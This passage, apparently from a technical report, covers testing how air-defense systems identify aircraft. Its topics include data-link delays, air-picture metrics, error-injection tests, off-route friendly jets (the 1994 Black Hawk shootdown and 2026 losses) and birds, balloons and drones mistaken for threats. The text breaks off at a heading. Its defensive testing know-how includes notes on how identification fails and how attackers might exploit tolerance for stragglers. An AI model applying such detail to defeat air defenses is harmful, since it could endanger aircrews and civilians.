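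The computer can correct for a delay if the message includes the time of measurement and both units' clocks agree. Scenarios therefore need late messages with the right time and prompt messages with the wrong time. Software that handles the first kind perfectly will still move a report to the wrong place if its time is wrong.

Dropouts vary in length as well as timing. The Gettysburg's link was down for about three hours on the night of the shootdown, long enough to make every label it had supplied useless. Keeping the last label is usually sensible during a ten-second gap, but after ten minutes the label may belong to an aircraft that has left. A scenario should also change a track's number during a gap, so that one unit keeps using the old number after the link returns.

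Units can also disagree about identity. One battery may label an aircraft "friend" because it received a Mode 5 reply, while another that received none labels it "unknown" or "hostile". The software may use the newest report or the one from the better sensor, or it may ask a person to decide. Testers should send the conflicting reports in both orders, since a rule that uses the newest will be right in one order and wrong in the other. They should also include a message with an identity value the standard doesn't define. Depending on the type of message, a receiver may discard the track or show it as "pending", so an airliner can vanish from one unit's screen and stay on another's.

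Testers can reproduce these effects without simulating a network's radio signals. McDonald describes ACES, a simulation used to study how units coordinate their engagements. Its users set update rates, protocols and the information exchanged, and it focuses on the characteristics that cause delays and double tracks rather than copying the detailed behavior of real networks. This is enough to find out how identification software reacts, but not how often a real network would fail.

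People sometimes transfer data between systems by hand. In 2025, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, described a Pentagon effort to move away from "swivel chair" analysis, in which an analyst reads data from one system and types it into another. A scenario that includes this manual step should include a mistyped track number.

### Measuring a shared air picture

The US military was working on these problems before the 2003 shootdowns. In 2000 it started a joint program for a "single integrated air picture". *Performance Metrics for Correlation and Tracking Algorithms* (Dietrich, 2001) describes this as a coherent picture built from radars, intelligence and other sources. The goal was for every object to have exactly one track on every unit's screen.

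*Implementing the JBMC2 Roadmap* (Dutchyshyn, 2005), a program briefing, lists problems it labels "deadly sins", including the lack of a common time standard, poor tracking, failure to agree on a common coordinate frame, and differences in how systems identify aircraft automatically. One slide compares two systems' views of the same sky. One view shows two aircraft where only one exists, and an aircraft that wrongly appears friendly.

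The program's main legacy for testers is a set of definitions, which the SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) sets out with formulas. These are the most useful for harmless aircraft:

| Measure | Calculation | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Objects with a track ÷ all objects | 100% |
| Ambiguity | Tracks that match a real object ÷ objects with a track | 1 |
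| Spurious tracks | Tracks that match nothing ÷ all tracks | 0% |
| Track-number changes | (Numbers used for an object − 1) ÷ time tracked | 0 |
| Correct identity | Correctly labeled objects ÷ objects with a track | 100% |
| Commonality | Tracks that all units hold with the same number, position and identity ÷ tracks that any unit holds | 100% |

If the example sector's 15 airliners appear as 17 tracks, ambiguity is 17 ÷ 15, or 1.13. An airliner with one "neutral" track and one "hostile" track counts as ambiguous, not as correct or incorrect. The task force scores friendly, hostile and neutral objects separately so that good results for missiles don't hide bad ones for airliners. Testers in a live exercise can't always tell a false track from a real airliner that nobody was monitoring, but they can estimate most of the measures by comparing units.

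These averages can still hide a fatal error. If one of the 15 airliners is labeled "hostile" for 30 seconds of a 15-minute run, which is long enough to fire, and all the other labels are right, the correct-identity score is 99.8%. The count of track-number changes uses the smallest set of numbers that covers the flight, so an airliner whose track alternates ten times between two numbers scores a single change. The task force's sample scoring rules treat "friend" and "hostile" as equally wrong labels for an airliner, although only "hostile" is likely to get it shot down.

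The default altitude tolerance for commonality is also very wide, at 20,000 feet in either direction. One ship could show an airliner at 13,000 feet while another showed it near sea level, and they would still count as agreeing on its altitude. A tester should tighten that tolerance and log every label change, with its time and duration, alongside the averages.

The briefings by Dutchyshyn and Fairbairn present the measures as requirements or yardsticks but give no scores, so they don't show whether the picture improved after 2003. The program turned to writing a computer model of correct behavior that all the services could build into their systems. A U.S. budget document shows Air Force spending on the program falling from $12.9 million to $1.8 million and then to nothing in fiscal 2012, when the service had no requirement for the work.

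The same faults appeared again in early 2016, when the Army tested its new command system in New Mexico and Texas. DOT&E reported significant problems with dual tracks and with deciding which unit should report a track. For most of one phase, workstations showed several false tracks while a single test aircraft was flying, and operators often struggled to pick out the targets that mattered. Relays failed repeatedly, each time cutting a radar or launcher off from the system. The system had a 6% chance of running for 72 hours without a serious failure, but the requirement was 90%.

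The Air Force's AWACS surveillance aircraft had similar trouble that year. According to Inside Defense, testers found that the upgraded version had difficulty consistently combining data from its own and outside sensors into "a coherent single track".

The Army's system performed well enough by 2023 to win approval for full production, but DOT&E classified its findings on how well the system detects and identifies aircraft, so there are no later public figures to compare with the duplicate tracks of 2016.

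### Finding the size at which a label is lost

Testers can look for the error size at which a civilian or friendly aircraft loses that label. They need to inject the error into sensor reports or data-link messages, not into finished tracks.

*Stone Soup* (2025), named after an open-source tracking framework, offers a model for the first stage. It uses recorded ADS-B flights as the true paths, simulates the bearing, range and elevation that several sensors would measure, and adds false detections. A tester can copy this setup and add an error to the bearings or elevations from one sensor. The framework's *Source code for stonesoup.metricgenerator.tracktotruthmetrics* calculates several of the air-picture measures, including track-number changes. The results apply only to the tracking software in the simulation, so the tester then has to repeat the runs on the air defense's own software.

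The expected limits in this table assume the 600-meter gate and 500-meter height tolerance used above:

| Error | How to inject it | Sizes to try first | Expected limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| North alignment | Add one angle to every bearing from one radar | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 degrees, then steps of 10 up to 180 | 0.35 degrees at 100 km |
| Elevation | Add one angle to every elevation from one radar | 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 degree | 0.29 degrees at 100 km |
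| Transponder altitude | Change the weather; leave true heights alone | 960 to 1,050 hPa; 20°C colder to 20°C warmer | Depends on height |
| Link delay | Hold back one unit's messages | 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30 seconds | 2.4 seconds for a fighter, if uncorrected |
| Link dropout | Stop one unit's messages | 5 seconds to 3 hours | However long the display keeps a label |
| Conflicting identity | Have a second unit send a different label | One message, then every message | Depends on the engagement doctrine |

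The tester first runs the traffic without the error and confirms that the airliner is labeled "neutral", then adds the error at each size in the table. If the airliner keeps its label at 0.2 degrees and loses it at 0.5, the tester tries 0.35, then the middle of whichever half contains the change. Five such runs locate the limit to within about 0.01 degrees.

The coarse steps have to come first because a larger error does not always produce a worse result. At 40 degrees, the misplaced airliner might coincide with another airliner's track and regain a civil label by accident. A tester who checked only zero and 40 degrees would then conclude that the system tolerates all the errors in between.

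Random measurement errors make results vary between runs, so the tester needs many runs at each size of added error. The size at which half the runs fail is easy to estimate but far too lenient as a limit. If no airliner loses its label in 300 runs, the true rate of label loss is probably below 1%. The tester should report the largest added error that meets a target like this and compare it with the errors crews make when they set up the equipment.

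"Losing a label" also needs a definition. The tester should record separately the error sizes at which "neutral" becomes "unknown", the label becomes "hostile" and the system recommends a launch. If the first two are far apart, the crew has time to notice the problem. The tester should then remove the error and time the recovery, because an airliner that stays "hostile" for two minutes after the radar is realigned is still in danger. Gertz (2002), in an MIT Lincoln Laboratory analysis of air traffic control trackers, included recovery from wrong correlations among the qualities to measure, along with accuracy, response to turns and tolerance of constant errors.

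Error limits found by testing each error alone don't hold when errors combine. Suppose an airliner 100 km away is flying across the radar's line of sight. A misalignment of 0.25 degrees displaces it by 436 meters, and an uncorrected delay of one second displaces it by 222 meters. Each error alone is inside the 600-meter gate. If both displace the airliner in the same direction, the total is 658 meters and the airliner appears twice. If the airliner flies the opposite way, the errors partly cancel, leaving 214 meters, and it keeps its label. Tests of combined errors should therefore include traffic in both directions.

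## Friendly aircraft off their planned routes or timings

Procedural identification checks an aircraft against a plan of the routes, altitudes, times and codes that commanders prescribe for friendly pilots. Military doctrine calls these rules airspace control measures. Pilots sometimes have to break them, and a pilot who follows them can still look hostile if the battery has a different version of the plan.

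### How the plan reaches the battery

In American practice, an airspace control plan sets the standing rules for an operation. An airspace control order, which the staff update as often as necessary, opens and closes particular routes and zones. An air tasking order lists the missions with their times and codes, and "special instructions" add details such as identification criteria. A battery's copy of these documents is only as recent as the last version its crew loaded.

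Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024), crews should confirm an interrogation result with at least one other source. An aircraft's planned route and timing often serve as that source, so if its transponder fails and it also leaves its route, crews lose both ways of identifying it. The doctrine makes Mode 5 the standard for entering a theater of operations, but Denmark and the Netherlands recorded that they had not finished introducing it. Allied aircraft without Mode 5 depend more on keeping to their planned routes and timings to be identified.

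Real values are hard to find, and the US services' shared handbook, ALSSA's *Airspace Control* (2023), has restricted distribution, so the numbers for the example sector are invented. A return corridor runs due north for 60 km to the shared airport. It is 10 km wide, covers heights from 1,500 to 2,100 meters and is open from 14:00 to 14:20. Friendly jets flying at 250 meters a second enter the sector 80 km west and 60 km south of the airport, fly 80 km east and then turn north into the corridor. They should reach the corridor at 14:08 and the airport at 14:12.

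### Why aircraft leave the plan

A pilot who is short of fuel may fly straight to the airport, which cuts the distance from 140 km to 100 km and gets the jet there 2 minutes 40 seconds early. The direct path takes the jet up to 34 km from the nearest part of its planned route and brings it in from the southwest. The pilot may also stay high to save fuel and then descend steeply.

Battle damage can disable a jet's transponder, radio and data link together, while also leaving it slow and struggling to hold altitude. A thunderstorm over the corridor pushes every returning jet to the same side. Commanders may send a jet to a second target, so it returns an hour late from a new direction, perhaps after the identification codes have changed.

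A jet that reaches the corridor only ten minutes late can enter while the corridor is open but still be 30 km from the airport, and flying straight toward it, when the corridor closes. Software that applies the time window literally could then stop labeling the jet friendly. The Gettysburg's crew made a similar mistake without any software rule, believing that all friendly aircraft had landed.

Friendly aircraft can also appear off route because they and the battery have different versions of the plan. Suppose the staff move a corridor 15 km east at 13:30 and the battery loads the change, but an allied squadron was briefed at noon. Its four jets follow their orders exactly, and the battery sees them 10 km outside the corridor's edge.

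Testers should script the cause, such as damage to a jet, and derive the aircraft's deviations from it. Drawing each deviation independently at random would almost never produce the combination that one damaged jet does.

### The Black Hawks of 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. A coalition was keeping Iraqi aircraft out of the area, and the crew of an AWACS radar plane were controlling the coalition's flights. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reviews the official accident investigation. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, show how far the helicopters' rules and the fighters' rules had drifted apart:

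| Subject | Helicopter crews | F-15 pilots | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 code | Used 42, the code for outside the zone | Expected 52, the code for inside | Give one unit the neighboring zone's code |
| Entry to the zone | Had permission to enter before the fighters had searched it | Did not know of the exception | Leave an exception out of the battery's copy |
| Flight times | Flew as needs arose | Had an order that read "as required" | Replace a time window with a blank |
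| Radio | Stayed on the frequency for flights on their way to the zone | Used the zone's frequency | Put the friendly aircraft out of radio contact |

Some fighter pilots did have the helicopters' schedule. The head of an F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get it because F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The commander of the operation flew with that squadron and assumed everyone had the same information.

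The accident board's president attributed the missing Mode 1 reply to the helicopters' use of the wrong code. GAO disagreed, citing an Air Force analysis of the settings the pilots had described, which found that on some attempts the F-15s should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code. Leveson and colleagues apply this correction to Mode 4, but GAO applied it only to the two unencrypted modes. The helicopters' Mode 2 codes were correct. The airspace control order listed Modes 2 and 4 as the main means of identification, but the lead pilot had briefed Modes 1 and 4.

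The lead pilot received a friendly Mode 4 reply for about a second, then nothing, and nobody established why. The print edition of GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident* reproduces the investigation board president's list of possible reasons, which include a wrong setting, garbled replies from two helicopters close together, and mountains blocking the signal.

Unlike a missing reply, a wrong code at least shows that the aircraft has a working transponder, but a tester who accepted the president's explanation without question would treat the two as the same condition.

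The AWACS began receiving intermittent Mode 1 and 2 replies from the helicopters about seven minutes before the shootdown. The replies grew more frequent for three minutes and then continued without a break for two. In the last two minutes, the helicopters and fighters were too close together on the consoles to tell apart. The AWACS crew never told the F-15 pilots that friendly helicopters were in the area. A scenario can copy this pattern by making the evidence best a few minutes before the decision and useless at the time of the decision.

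The pilots then tried to identify the helicopters by eye. Each made one pass, and the lead pilot said he looked for three to four seconds. He mistook the Black Hawks, which carried extra fuel tanks on stub wings, for Soviet-designed Hinds. If a test lets a crew send a fighter to look at an unknown aircraft, the fighter's identification should sometimes be wrong.

The AWACS crew had also trained on a bad scenario. According to Leveson and colleagues, the crew's only joint simulator session used out-of-date maps and rules, and its list of friendly participants left out the Black Hawks. Within a day of the shootdown, commanders added helicopter flight times to the tasking order and required every aircraft to confirm by radio that its Mode 4 worked before entering the zone.

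### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Friendly forces brought down four more American jets in 2026, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, confirms in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three F-15Es on the morning of 2 March, local time, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported in September that Congressional Research Service data also list the three as friendly-fire losses.

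It is less certain who fired. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot launched three missiles soon after Iranian drones had entered Kuwait's airspace. Binnie (2026) writes in *Iran conflict 2026* that the claim that one fighter shot down all three aircraft is uncorroborated. He describes an Iranian television interview in which pilots said their own low-level raid had confused the Kuwaitis. CENTCOM had not established the cause when it announced the losses, and the press reports do not explain why identification failed.

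The fourth jet, an F-16, went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment is that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). As of 6 December it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16, and the full investigation was still under way.

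New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treats the March losses as a warning about AI. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired the missiles, the losses are poor evidence for that warning, and testers can learn nothing about automated ground launchers from either case. The official statements don't say whether any of the four jets was off its route. The cases do show how dangerous the sky becomes when several friendly forces shoot at a raid at once.

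A scenario can reflect this by putting friendly fighters in the battery's sector with permission to fire. Their missiles appear as fast, unidentified tracks among friendly aircraft. A pilot who sees a wingman hit may also dive or turn sharply, leaving the planned route for a reason the battery has no information about.

### A graded set of deviations

The example corridor can supply a test set with four grades of each deviation. The upper limits are suggestions.

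| Deviation | On plan | Mild | Marked | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes early or late | 0 | 10 | 20 | 60, as after a time-zone mistake |
| Distance from planned route | 0 km | 4 km | 8 km | 34 km |
| Height | 1,800 m | 2,200 m | 3,000 m | 150 m |
| Codes | All correct | Wrong Mode 1 code | Expired Mode 5 keys as well | No reply in any mode |
| Battle damage | None | Speed down to 600 km/h | Radio and data link dead as well | Unable to hold height as well |

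Five deviations, each at four grades, make 1,024 combinations. If each scenario lasts ten minutes, a simulation running at 50 times real speed can complete them all in about three and a half hours, or 30 randomized repeats of each in just over four days.

The tester first has to define the correct responses. An aircraft that gives a valid Mode 5 reply should stay labeled "friendly" however late or far off its route it is. If it gives no valid reply, "unknown" is a reasonable label, but the system fails if it labels the aircraft "hostile" or recommends firing only because the aircraft is off its plan. The runs should cover each weapons control status.

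Most single deviations look like nothing in particular. Some combinations match an attack closely:

| Combination | Ordinary cause | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Direct line to the airport, steep descent, no replies | Low fuel and a power failure | Anti-radiation missile |
| 150 m high at 900 km/h, no replies, outside the corridor | Pilot stayed low to avoid enemy radar; transponder failed | Cruise missile |
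| 500 km/h, losing height, no radio or replies | Battle damage | Jet-powered attack drone |
| Low and slow, wrong code, no scheduled time | Helicopter on an errand, as in 1994 | Enemy helicopter or propeller-driven drone |
| On the route but late, a few minutes behind a raid | Delayed return | Second wave of the attack |

The first row resembles the British Tornado's return to base in 2003. The crewed runs should concentrate on these five. They should also include the same flights with one fault corrected, such as a failed radio, to see which evidence the crew needed.

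### Should pilots simply follow the plan?

Air commanders can reply that the plan exists to keep friendly aircraft safe and that pilots should follow it. Tolerating stragglers also carries a risk, because an enemy who learns that a battery does so can send a missile along a straggler's path. If the system waits 30 seconds to check an off-route track, a missile flying at 250 meters a second gets 7.5 km closer. The day before the F-15Es went down, an Iranian drone evaded the defenses at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers (Arab Times, *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses*, 2026). NATO accepts that limits on air defenses may let attackers through.

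Discipline can't eliminate these deviations, though. If 99% of the 41,000 coalition sorties flown in 30 days over Iraq in 2003 had kept to the plan, 410 would have deviated from it, or about 14 a day. A pilot whose engine is on fire can't keep to a height limit, and the Black Hawk crews of 1994 were following the rules as they understood them. GAO found that other Black Hawk pilots routinely used the same wrong code and that nobody had corrected them.

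A test can measure this tradeoff. As with borrowed civil identities, the tester runs each row of the table of lookalikes twice, once with a friendly aircraft and once with an attacker. The tester then reports the share of friendly aircraft that the system declares hostile and the distance at which it recognizes the attacker. Commanders can use these results to choose how much tolerance to allow, and can set it differently for a quiet night and a heavy raid.

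The tester should also rerun every failure with the correct, current order loaded in the battery. If the false-hostile declarations disappear, the easiest remedy is to get orders to every unit faster, and the engagement rules can stay as strict as they are.

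## Birds, balloons and harmless drones

The airspace below a few hundred meters contains gulls, party balloons, hobbyists' drones and the drones of police and border agencies. An air-defense battery that guards an airport against small attack drones must detect objects of this size, so it will detect the harmless ones too.

### Why small, slow objects look alike

The strength of a radar echo depends on the target's radar cross-section, the area of an ideal reflector that would return the same echo. Svanström, Alonso-Fernandez and Englund (2022), in *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities*, give 0.02 square meters for a hobbyist's four-propeller drone and note that flying birds have similar values. Detection range shrinks with the fourth root of this area:

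range for the drone = range for a 1 m² target × ⁴√0.02 ≈ 0.38 × range for a 1 m² target

A radar that detects a 1 m² target at 50 km would therefore detect the drone at about 19 km against open sky. Near the ground, the radar must also separate the drone's echo from much stronger echoes off hills, trees and vehicles, known as ground clutter.

Radars suppress clutter by discarding echoes from objects that barely move toward or away from the antenna. A drone flying at 20 meters a second, at 60 degrees to the line of sight, closes at only 10 meters a second. If the filter discards echoes below 12 meters a second, the radar loses the drone whenever it turns that far across the beam, and the drone may reappear as a new track without a label. Lowering the limit to 5 keeps the drone at that angle but also lets in more birds and cars.

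General Glen VanHerck, then head of the joint US-Canadian air-defense command, told reporters that the US military loosened such filters in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the country. Within three days, American fighters shot down three unidentified objects over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron. President Joe Biden said on 16 February that intelligence agencies thought all three were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or research institutions.

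Radar tracks don't distinguish birds from drones well. EUROCONTROL (2025) gives typical bearing errors for counter-drone radars of 0.5 to 3 degrees, and 3 degrees is about 260 meters at a range of 5 km. The slowest of these radars update about every three seconds. A gull or a drone flying at 15 meters a second covers only about 50 meters in that time, so on a radar with both limitations the two appear as wobbly tracks at the same speed.

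### Evidence that separates them

Spinning propellers add rapid frequency shifts to a radar echo, known as a micro-Doppler signature. Balloons have none, and a bird's wingbeats produce a slower one. The blades are usually plastic, and their echoes are 20 to 25 decibels (roughly 100 to 300 times) weaker than the body's. By the fourth-root rule, a radar can detect the propellers only within about a quarter to a third of the distance at which it first detects the drone. If it detects the drone at 5 km, the signature appears at 1.2 to 1.6 km. At 20 meters a second, the drone takes about three minutes to cover the gap, and until then the radar can classify it only by its path, speed and echo strength.

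Other sensors also have gaps. The table draws on Svanström and colleagues; CEN's *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), a test method from the European standards body; and *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), an overview of the project behind that method.

| Evidence | What it can show | When it fails | Harmless object that can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller signature | Spinning blades | At long range | Any civil drone |
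| Video camera | Shape | Darkness, fog, wrong focus | A bird too far away to show its wings |
| Thermal camera | Warm batteries and motors | Heavy rain, dense fog, hot days | The sunlit edge of a cloud |
| Radio receiver | The link between drone and pilot | Drones on a stored route; cities full of signals | A hobbyist's drone |
| Microphone | Rotor noise | Beyond about 1 km in quiet country, a few hundred meters in a city | A helicopter |
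| Broadcast identity or flight list | The operator | Drones without the equipment; lists that agencies don't share | Another agency's drone |

Radio evidence has the same weakness as IFF. A control signal shows that the object is probably a drone, but the absence of one does not distinguish a bird or balloon from a pre-programmed drone. Combining sensors helps, yet 53% of the 144 counter-drone products in the European overview rely on a single detection method. Test scenarios should therefore include harmless objects that give a product's only sensor no identifying information.

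### El Paso and Fort Hancock, February 2026

Late on 10 February 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the airspace around El Paso, Texas, for what was meant to be ten days, but reopened it within hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy attributed the closure to a Mexican cartel drone and wrote that "the threat has been neutralized". But Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), an NPR report, quotes an unnamed US official as saying that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection use a laser against a suspected cartel drone, which now appeared to have been a foil party balloon.

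*Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example Of Drone Defense* (Altman, 2026) notes that other news organizations also reported a balloon. Representative Veronica Escobar of El Paso publicly rejected the cartel-drone explanation for the closure and said Congress had heard something else. In June, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* (Lopez, 2026) reported that the New Mexico congressman was still asking for more information. The balloon explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources.

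The dispute between the agencies was about the laser. Altman cites a New York Times report that the FAA had not finished assessing the risk to other aircraft and had warned that it might have to close the airspace. A beam that misses or burns through its target continues past it. The closure forced medical evacuation flights to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles (72 km) away.

On 26 February, the military used the laser on a "seemingly threatening" drone near the border. The drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection, according to members of Congress cited in *Pentagon and FAA to conduct anti-drone laser tests after earlier deployments closed* (Ding, 2026). The FAA closed the airspace around Fort Hancock, about 50 miles (80 km) southeast of El Paso. The Pentagon and the FAA then agreed to test the laser in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March to address the FAA's safety concerns. A laser that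 resolved those concerns would still have destroyed the Customs and Border Protection drone.

If the anonymous accounts are right, the operators at El Paso mistook the type of object. At Fort Hancock they had the type right and the owner wrong. A better camera might prevent the first error but could easily miss the second, which calls for agencies to share their flight lists. Four short runs cover both:

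| Object | Evidence available | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Foil balloon drifting with the wind | Radar echo, no propellers, no radio signal | Not a drone |
| Drone flying the same path | Propeller signature once it is close | Drone, owner unknown |
| Border agency's drone, on the operator's flight list | Drone signature and a matching flight | Friendly |
| The same drone, missing from the list | Drone signature only | Unknown, so call the agency |

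The first run needs realistic wind. A balloon moves with the air around it, which helps identify it if the system has the wind at that height. If the wind is 4 meters a second from the west at the ground and 10 from the southwest at 150 meters, a system that relies on a ground weather station would wrongly classify a balloon at 150 meters as flying under its own power.

The military kept using lasers along the border. US Northern Command said a laser disabled three drones in the Rio Grande Valley on 25 and 26 August (Corpi, 2026, *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*). Military officials told CBS News that a laser had downed 11 drones in less than two weeks (*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*, 2026). To calculate an error rate from such counts, a tester would need to know who owned each drone and how many harmless objects the operators had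 watched and left alone.

### A public dataset with look-alikes

Svanström and colleagues trained camera detectors to recognize birds, airplanes and helicopters as well as drones, because people and machines confuse these with drones. Their public dataset has 650 video clips and 90 sound clips, many of them recorded around three Swedish airports. They sorted the video by the object's apparent width, from more than 15 pixels ("close") to fewer than 5 ("distant").

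The thermal camera's detector found fewer drones as they appeared smaller, from 88% in close images to 80% at medium distance and 48% in distant ones. At medium distance, only about half of its "bird" labels were correct. Accepting only high-confidence labels raised the share of labels that were correct from 82% to 99.9%, averaged over all four kinds of object, but cut the share of objects found from 72% to 11%. A buyer who saw only the share of correct labels could choose the setting that misses 89% of objects.

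The researchers also reviewed ten minutes of video with no drone in front of the cameras. The detectors produced 31 false detections, 21 from clouds and 10 from insects. Three of the 31 carried the label "drone". When the researchers required two sensors to agree, none remained. The hourly rate is therefore 186 false detections, 18 false drone labels or zero, depending on what the tester counts and whether two sensors must agree.

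The clips are easier than real conditions. They show drones in daylight, no more than 200 meters away, and the test set has roughly equal numbers of each kind of object, whereas birds vastly outnumber drones over most places. The dataset also has no balloons, so a detector trained on it can only ignore a party balloon or misclassify it as one of the dataset's four classes.

### The European test method

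CEN's method comes from COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded project that worked with police forces. The method is a preliminary agreement, not yet an official standard. It defines ten scenarios, including a prison, an airport, a stadium and a land border, and the project tested it in Greece, Belgium and Spain. Each test drone carried a satellite-navigation logger. The companies recorded their systems' reports in a common format, and analysts compared these with the logger data.

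Harmless objects play a smaller part in test scenarios. CEN calls birds a significant source of false positives and asks for a falconer with one or more birds at the test site. It also suggests runs without an intruding drone, to provoke false alarms. But testers do not track the birds, since they are not the targets, so they don't know how many flew past. A falcon could carry a small logger, but one trained falcon does not represent a flock of gulls well.

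The timing of the tests can also favor one product over another. Radars interfere with each other, so CEN has testers run them one after the other. One company's radar might then be tested at noon under an empty sky, and the next company's in the evening, when gulls are flying. *An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions* (Mohamoud, van de Pol and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the same project, makes the density of birds and harmless drones a setting of the scenario. Testers can choose that density in a simulation, but in a field trial somebody has to count the birds and drones.

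The CEN method includes harmless drones, such as an authorized drone that strays from its flight plan while still broadcasting its identity, and a very light drone that needs neither permission nor a broadcast. However, it requires an alarm for every drone inside the monitored area, whoever owns it. This makes sense for a police force that will send an officer to look. If the system were connected to a weapon, the method would still count an alarm for the Fort Hancock drone as a correct detection, so an air-defense tester needs a separate score for identifying who owns the drone.

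That score matters because most people who fly drones where they shouldn't are not attackers. The European overview attributed 64% of more than 200 incidents to operators who were careless, did not know the rules or habitually broke them without necessarily meaning harm, and 10% to terrorists.

The project has not released the trial results because its researchers consider performance data on these products security-sensitive, so buyers have no public false-alarm figures from the trials to compare. NATO's annual counter-drone exercise concentrates on whether different equipment can work together, but two systems that exchange tracks flawlessly can still both mistake a gull for a drone.

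### False alarms per hour and per object

CEN and Mohamoud and colleagues define the false-alarm rate in the same way:

false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all alarms

CEN recommends runs without drones, but in such a run this rate is 100% if the system raises even one alarm and undefined if it raises none. The European overview measures false positives by duration instead. One gull that the system calls a drone for ten minutes therefore counts the same as 60 gulls that it calls drones for ten seconds each, although the 60 gulls would give the crew 60 alarms to deal with.

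Testers can also quote false alarms per hour, which depend on the traffic:

false alarms an hour = harmless objects an hour × share of them that cause an alarm

Suppose a system raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless objects and detects nine of every ten test drones. The counts of harmless objects here are invented:

| Setting | Harmless objects an hour | Test drones an hour | False alarms an hour | False share of all alarms |
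|---|---|---|---|---|
| January noon, farmland | 30 | 10 | 0.3 | 3% |
| June Saturday afternoon, edge of town | 150 | 10 | 1.5 | 14% |
| October dusk, near a lake where gulls roost | 1,200 | 10 | 12 | 57% |
| The same dusk, no test drones | 1,200 | 0 | 12 | 100% |

All four rows describe the same system. A company that tests in January can truthfully advertise one false alarm every three hours, while a company that tests a system twice as good by the lake has to report six an hour. Only the rate per harmless object, which is the false-hostile rate applied to small objects, ranks the two systems correctly.

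The hourly figure still matters to the crew, since 12 alarms an hour means one every five minutes. A test report should give both figures and the number of harmless objects of each kind, because a system that handles gulls well may fail on every balloon.

### Specifying clutter by season, hour and place

The animals in the air change with the season. Bird migration peaks in spring and autumn, with many birds flying at night, and insects are most numerous in warm weather. Trees in leaf can hide a low drone from a camera. Time of day also matters. Gulls commute between roosts and feeding grounds around dawn and dusk, hobbyists mostly fly on free afternoons, and weather stations release balloons at fixed times, usually twice a day. Landfills, lakes and coasts attract birds, and vehicles on a busy road add to the radar's clutter.

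For each combination, the tester needs the number of objects per hour, how long each stays in view, and typical heights, speeds and echo strengths. If each bird stays in view for two minutes, an average of 40 are in view at a rate of 1,200 birds per hour, and one at 30 per hour. By comparison, the whole example sector has 15 civil aircraft.

Bird counts should come from a separate sensor, such as a radar built for bird surveys, backed up by observers with binoculars. The radar under test can't supply them because its speed filter removes some of the birds. For the same reason, testers who simulate clutter have to inject it ahead of the filter.

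Rare hours can produce a large share of the errors. Suppose the gulls fill the sky for two hours at dusk on 90 days a year and cause 12 false alarms an hour, while the other 8,580 hours of the year average 0.3. The dusk hours make up 2% of the year but account for 2,160 of its 4,734 false alarms, or 46%. Testers should oversample these hours and weight the results, as with airliners in an emergency.

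Testing during busy hours also saves time. To show that a system mistakes fewer than one bird in 10,000 for a drone, a tester needs about 30,000 birds without an error, which takes 25 hours at the lake or 1,000 hours over the January fields. This calculation assumes that the birds are independent, but birds in a flock are not. If 200 starlings fly past together, the tester should count them as one object, because a system that mistakes one of them for a drone may well make the same mistake about the rest.

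## Missile and drone raids while civil flights continue

A crew can usually sort out a silent transponder or a misplaced track on a quiet night, when it has minutes to spare for each aircraft. A raid removes that time and also changes how civil aircraft fly and what data they send.

### What a raid changes

Suppose one operator needs 20 seconds to check each unidentified track. If 16 new tracks appear within two minutes, ten are still waiting at the end, and checking them all takes another 200 seconds. A cruise missile flying at 800 km/h covers 44 km in that time. An airliner that loses its label during the raid joins the same queue. The battery's own missiles and falling wreckage add more tracks.

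Data links fill up when every unit reports at once, which may be why the launcher that shot down Flight 752 could not reach its headquarters. Crews may also switch to automatic engagement, and someone has to remember to switch back afterward.

During a raid, air traffic controllers turn airliners around, hold them in circles or send them to other airports, often without telling the air-defense battery. The defender may jam satellite navigation to stop drones, which removes or corrupts the positions that airliners broadcast over ADS-B just when the battery needs them.

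### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

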